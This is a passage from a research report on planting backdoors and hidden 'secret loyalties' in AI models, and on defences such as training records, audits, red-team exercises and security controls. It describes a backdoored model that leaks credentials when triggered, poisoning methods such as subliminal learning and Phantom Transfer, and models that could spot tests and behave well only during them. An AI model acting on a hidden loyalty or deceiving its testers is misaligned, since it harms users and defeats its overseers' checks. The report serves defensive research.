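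The more important change is in who needs protection. In *BadNets*, it is a customer who receives a model from a supplier and cannot see how it was trained. A frontier developer trains the model itself and has the data, the logs and every saved version. The developer therefore has far more evidence than the customer, but it also has to defend all of that material against employees and intruders.

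Companies that download open-weight models still face the same risk as the customer in *BadNets*. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open-weight models, using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. The model worked normally inside OpenAI's Codex programming tool until the trigger appeared, then handed over the project's login credentials. This is much more harmful than misreading a road sign, but the basic method is the same as in *BadNets* in 2017.

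Secret loyalties are more clearly new. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* distinguishes them by how widely the loyalty is active and how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do. The model in *BadNets* is at the bottom of both scales, since it responds to one sticker with one kind of mistake. A model at the top of both would look for opportunities in every conversation and decide for itself how to help its principal.

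Older detection methods are less useful at that end. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that trigger inversion methods such as Neural Cleanse rely on the trigger acting as a shortcut. A model that judges from the whole situation when to act may have no such shortcut. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* criticises research on models in which a fixed phrase always sets off the same behaviour, because a developer's ordinary checks would probably catch such a model before release.

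Banerjee is unsure how dangerous basic backdoors are. A backdoor that inserted flaws into all American code would do enormous damage, but it would activate so often that testers would probably find it. One that responds only to an obscure variable name is easier to hide, but affects only code that contains the name. An attacker who had already broken into a company could add the name to its code, so the backdoor would suit a targeted operation better than an attack on a whole economy. A secret loyalty could in principle avoid this trade-off, because a capable model could recognise a test and behave well during it.

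How soon this could happen is uncertain. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) reports that people can already train simple loyalties into open-weight models, and that tests of the models' answers fail to find them. It also mentions a commercial model that consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. This does not show that anyone planted a loyalty, since a model can pick up such a habit by accident.

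### Keeping a record of how the model was made

Much of the proposed research starts from the idea that a developer should be able to prove what went into its model. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record the source and date of each document, every change their filters made, and, for text written by AI, which model wrote it. The records should be kept in storage that lets staff add entries but not alter old ones. The developer should also sign each saved version of the model, and two people should approve any release. The developer could test its filters by deliberately adding harmful samples and checking whether the filters remove them.

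For a complete record, the developer would save the weights, the settings and the batch of data at every training step. Saving a one-terabyte model after each of 100,000 steps would take 100,000 terabytes of storage. Hashes don't solve this problem during training, because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed value to compare them with. At present, two training runs may differ even if nobody has tampered with them. Banerjee and Aarne suggest research on making training exactly repeatable, so that an auditor could rerun part of it and check that the result is the same.

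Banerjee describes a useful test for a developer that has a trustworthy copy of the data. The developer could run all of it through the finished model and watch for dangerous behaviour. In an ordinary backdoor attack, the poisoned documents contain the trigger, so the test would eventually feed it to the model and set off the behaviour. This would take a great deal of computing power, and the developer might need to know which kind of misbehaviour to look for.

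The test would be less reliable against newer attacks whose training data look harmless. In experiments on "subliminal learning", researchers told a model to like owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to like owls, but only if both had started from the same base model. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on the goals of the good Terminator from the second film in the series. When they told it that the year was 1984, it adopted the goals of the evil Terminator from the first film, which were not in its training data. In a third, known as Phantom Transfer, a language model failed to pick out the poisoned examples even after researchers had explained exactly how the attack worked. A developer can't rely on reading the data to catch attacks like these, and also needs to know who or what produced the data.

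### Audits and mock attacks

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) divides the research by how much security the developer has. It considers three plans:

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits the trained model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prevents anyone from replacing the released model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data | Yes | No | No |

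Forethought suspected in January 2026 that frontier companies were at Plan C. An attacker who can access such a company's servers can train a disloyal copy separately and substitute it for the released model, without poisoning any data. Preventing this takes ordinary security, so Forethought would give Plan C only about 5 per cent of additional machine-learning research, with 55 per cent for Plan B and 40 per cent for Plan A.

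It proposes a contest for Plans A and B. The defenders choose their filters and audits, then leave them unchanged while the attackers try to plant a dangerous behaviour. If the attackers fail, they get more information or better access until they succeed. The attackers' method then stays fixed while the defenders look for a defence against it. For example, the defenders could plant ten passwords and train the model to ignore them, in the hope that it will also ignore one they don't know about. Nobody knows yet whether this would work on a capable model, but the contest could test it.

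Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise larger exercises. Their precedent is Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which NSA staff used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and essential services. The results helped lead to the creation of the organisation that became US Cyber Command. In the AI version, intelligence agencies would try to break into developers' systems and specialist companies would try to poison models on separate test equipment, because few teams are good at both. One or two developers would volunteer at first, and by the third year those with large federal contracts might have to take part.

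The exercises need separate equipment because a successful attack on a real training run could ruin a very expensive model, but using separate equipment makes them less realistic. Banerjee and Aarne also say they don't know how to simulate poisoned web data, since the poison would have to survive the entire training process. So the exercises would probably reveal more about break-ins and insiders than about poisoned web pages.

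Industry is also working on inspection. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports properties of backdoors that could form the basis of a practical scanner. Microsoft and Nvidia jointly advise companies to check the signature on an open-weight model before testing its behaviour, because the tests don't show where the file came from.

### Do defenders have the advantage?

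The most detailed reasons for optimism come from Banerjee himself. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, he argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, meaning harmful goals that a model develops without anyone intending it. He gives five reasons:

1. Defenders can copy the attacker's method, plant loyalties in their own models and study the traces that it leaves.
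2. He expects attackers to use an AI research assistant to do the technical work, so a developer can monitor the instructions that people give it.
3. A loyalty in one company's model is unlikely to be in another's, so customers can have models from several companies check each other's work.
4. Once a developer has identified an attacker, it can shut that person out and train the model again.
5. There are few plausible principals. He estimates about 25 of high priority, such as heads of AI companies and senior officials, and 500 to 2,000 people if one includes technical staff with access to training.

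These are good reasons to think the problem is manageable, but some depend on conditions that may not hold. Banerjee calls the first a weak claim, because he says only that a detection method might exist. The second depends on the attacker using the developer's own assistant. A state that had stolen the weights could run the assistant on its own computers, where the developer would not see the instructions. The third is weaker if one company moves far ahead of the others, which Banerjee thinks is more likely than not. The fourth works well against an employee but much less well against an intelligence agency, which can send someone else.

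*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* adds that an outside attacker has to enter the training process through a point the developer controls. The developer can block the attacker there or later find traces in the logs, data or code. This is an advantage over problems that arise in training without an attacker. But the public web gives attackers a very wide way in, and senior staff may be able to override the controls or alter the logs.

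Timing also favours the defender. Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the developer, who can then inspect the data and the model. The advantage is larger if the developer has kept its data and has time to examine the model before release, so it depends on the records that IAPS says are missing.

None of this shows that integrity is better protected than the weights. Banerjee's comparison is with accidental misalignment, which may be harder than either. He isn't confident that developers have the necessary monitoring, logging and security, and he expects secret loyalties to become a serious risk within a few years. *Secretly loyal AIs* is more optimistic and calls the problem "very tractable", but it also recommends roadmaps like RAND's. So the optimists and IAPS agree about what developers should do and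 differ mainly on how hard it will be.

### Which defences against theft also protect integrity?

A developer that has worked through RAND's levels has already done part of the work.

| Measure | Against theft | Against secret changes |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access, with two people to approve it | Helps | Helps |
| Isolated network | Helps | Keeps out intruders, but not poisoned data that the developer brings in |
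| Limit on outgoing data | Slows the transfer of weights | Does not help |
| Limits on customers' queries | Slow distillation | Do not help |
| Confidential computing with attestation | Helps while the model is running | Shows which program a server loaded, but not whether the model is free of backdoors |
| Recomputing a sample of answers | Limits hidden data | Can reveal a replaced model, if the reference copy is sound |
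| Signatures and hashes | Do not help | Reveal changes made after signing |
| Records of training data | Do not help | Help to trace poisoned documents |

Defenses against theft and sabotage overlap most in access control, which also hinders an employee who wants to poison private training data or an intruder who wants to replace the model. Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to avoid competing sets of rules by writing one standard for both threats, with integrity protections at security levels SL3, SL4 and SL5.

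A saboteur may need to move very little data, and would move it into the developer's systems rather than out of them. Help Net Security reports that Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor they call BadEngram by changing about 0.02 per cent of a model's parameters. That share of a one-terabyte model would be roughly 200 megabytes. A limit on incoming data would hardly help, since developers bring in enormous amounts of text for training.

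Some integrity measures could make theft easier. RAND advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, but a full training record consists of thousands of saved versions, and the later ones are nearly as valuable as the finished model. A developer could keep only the hashes of most versions, which take up almost no space and are worthless to a thief. But an auditor would have to run the old versions to find out when a backdoor first appeared, which is impossible with only their hashes.
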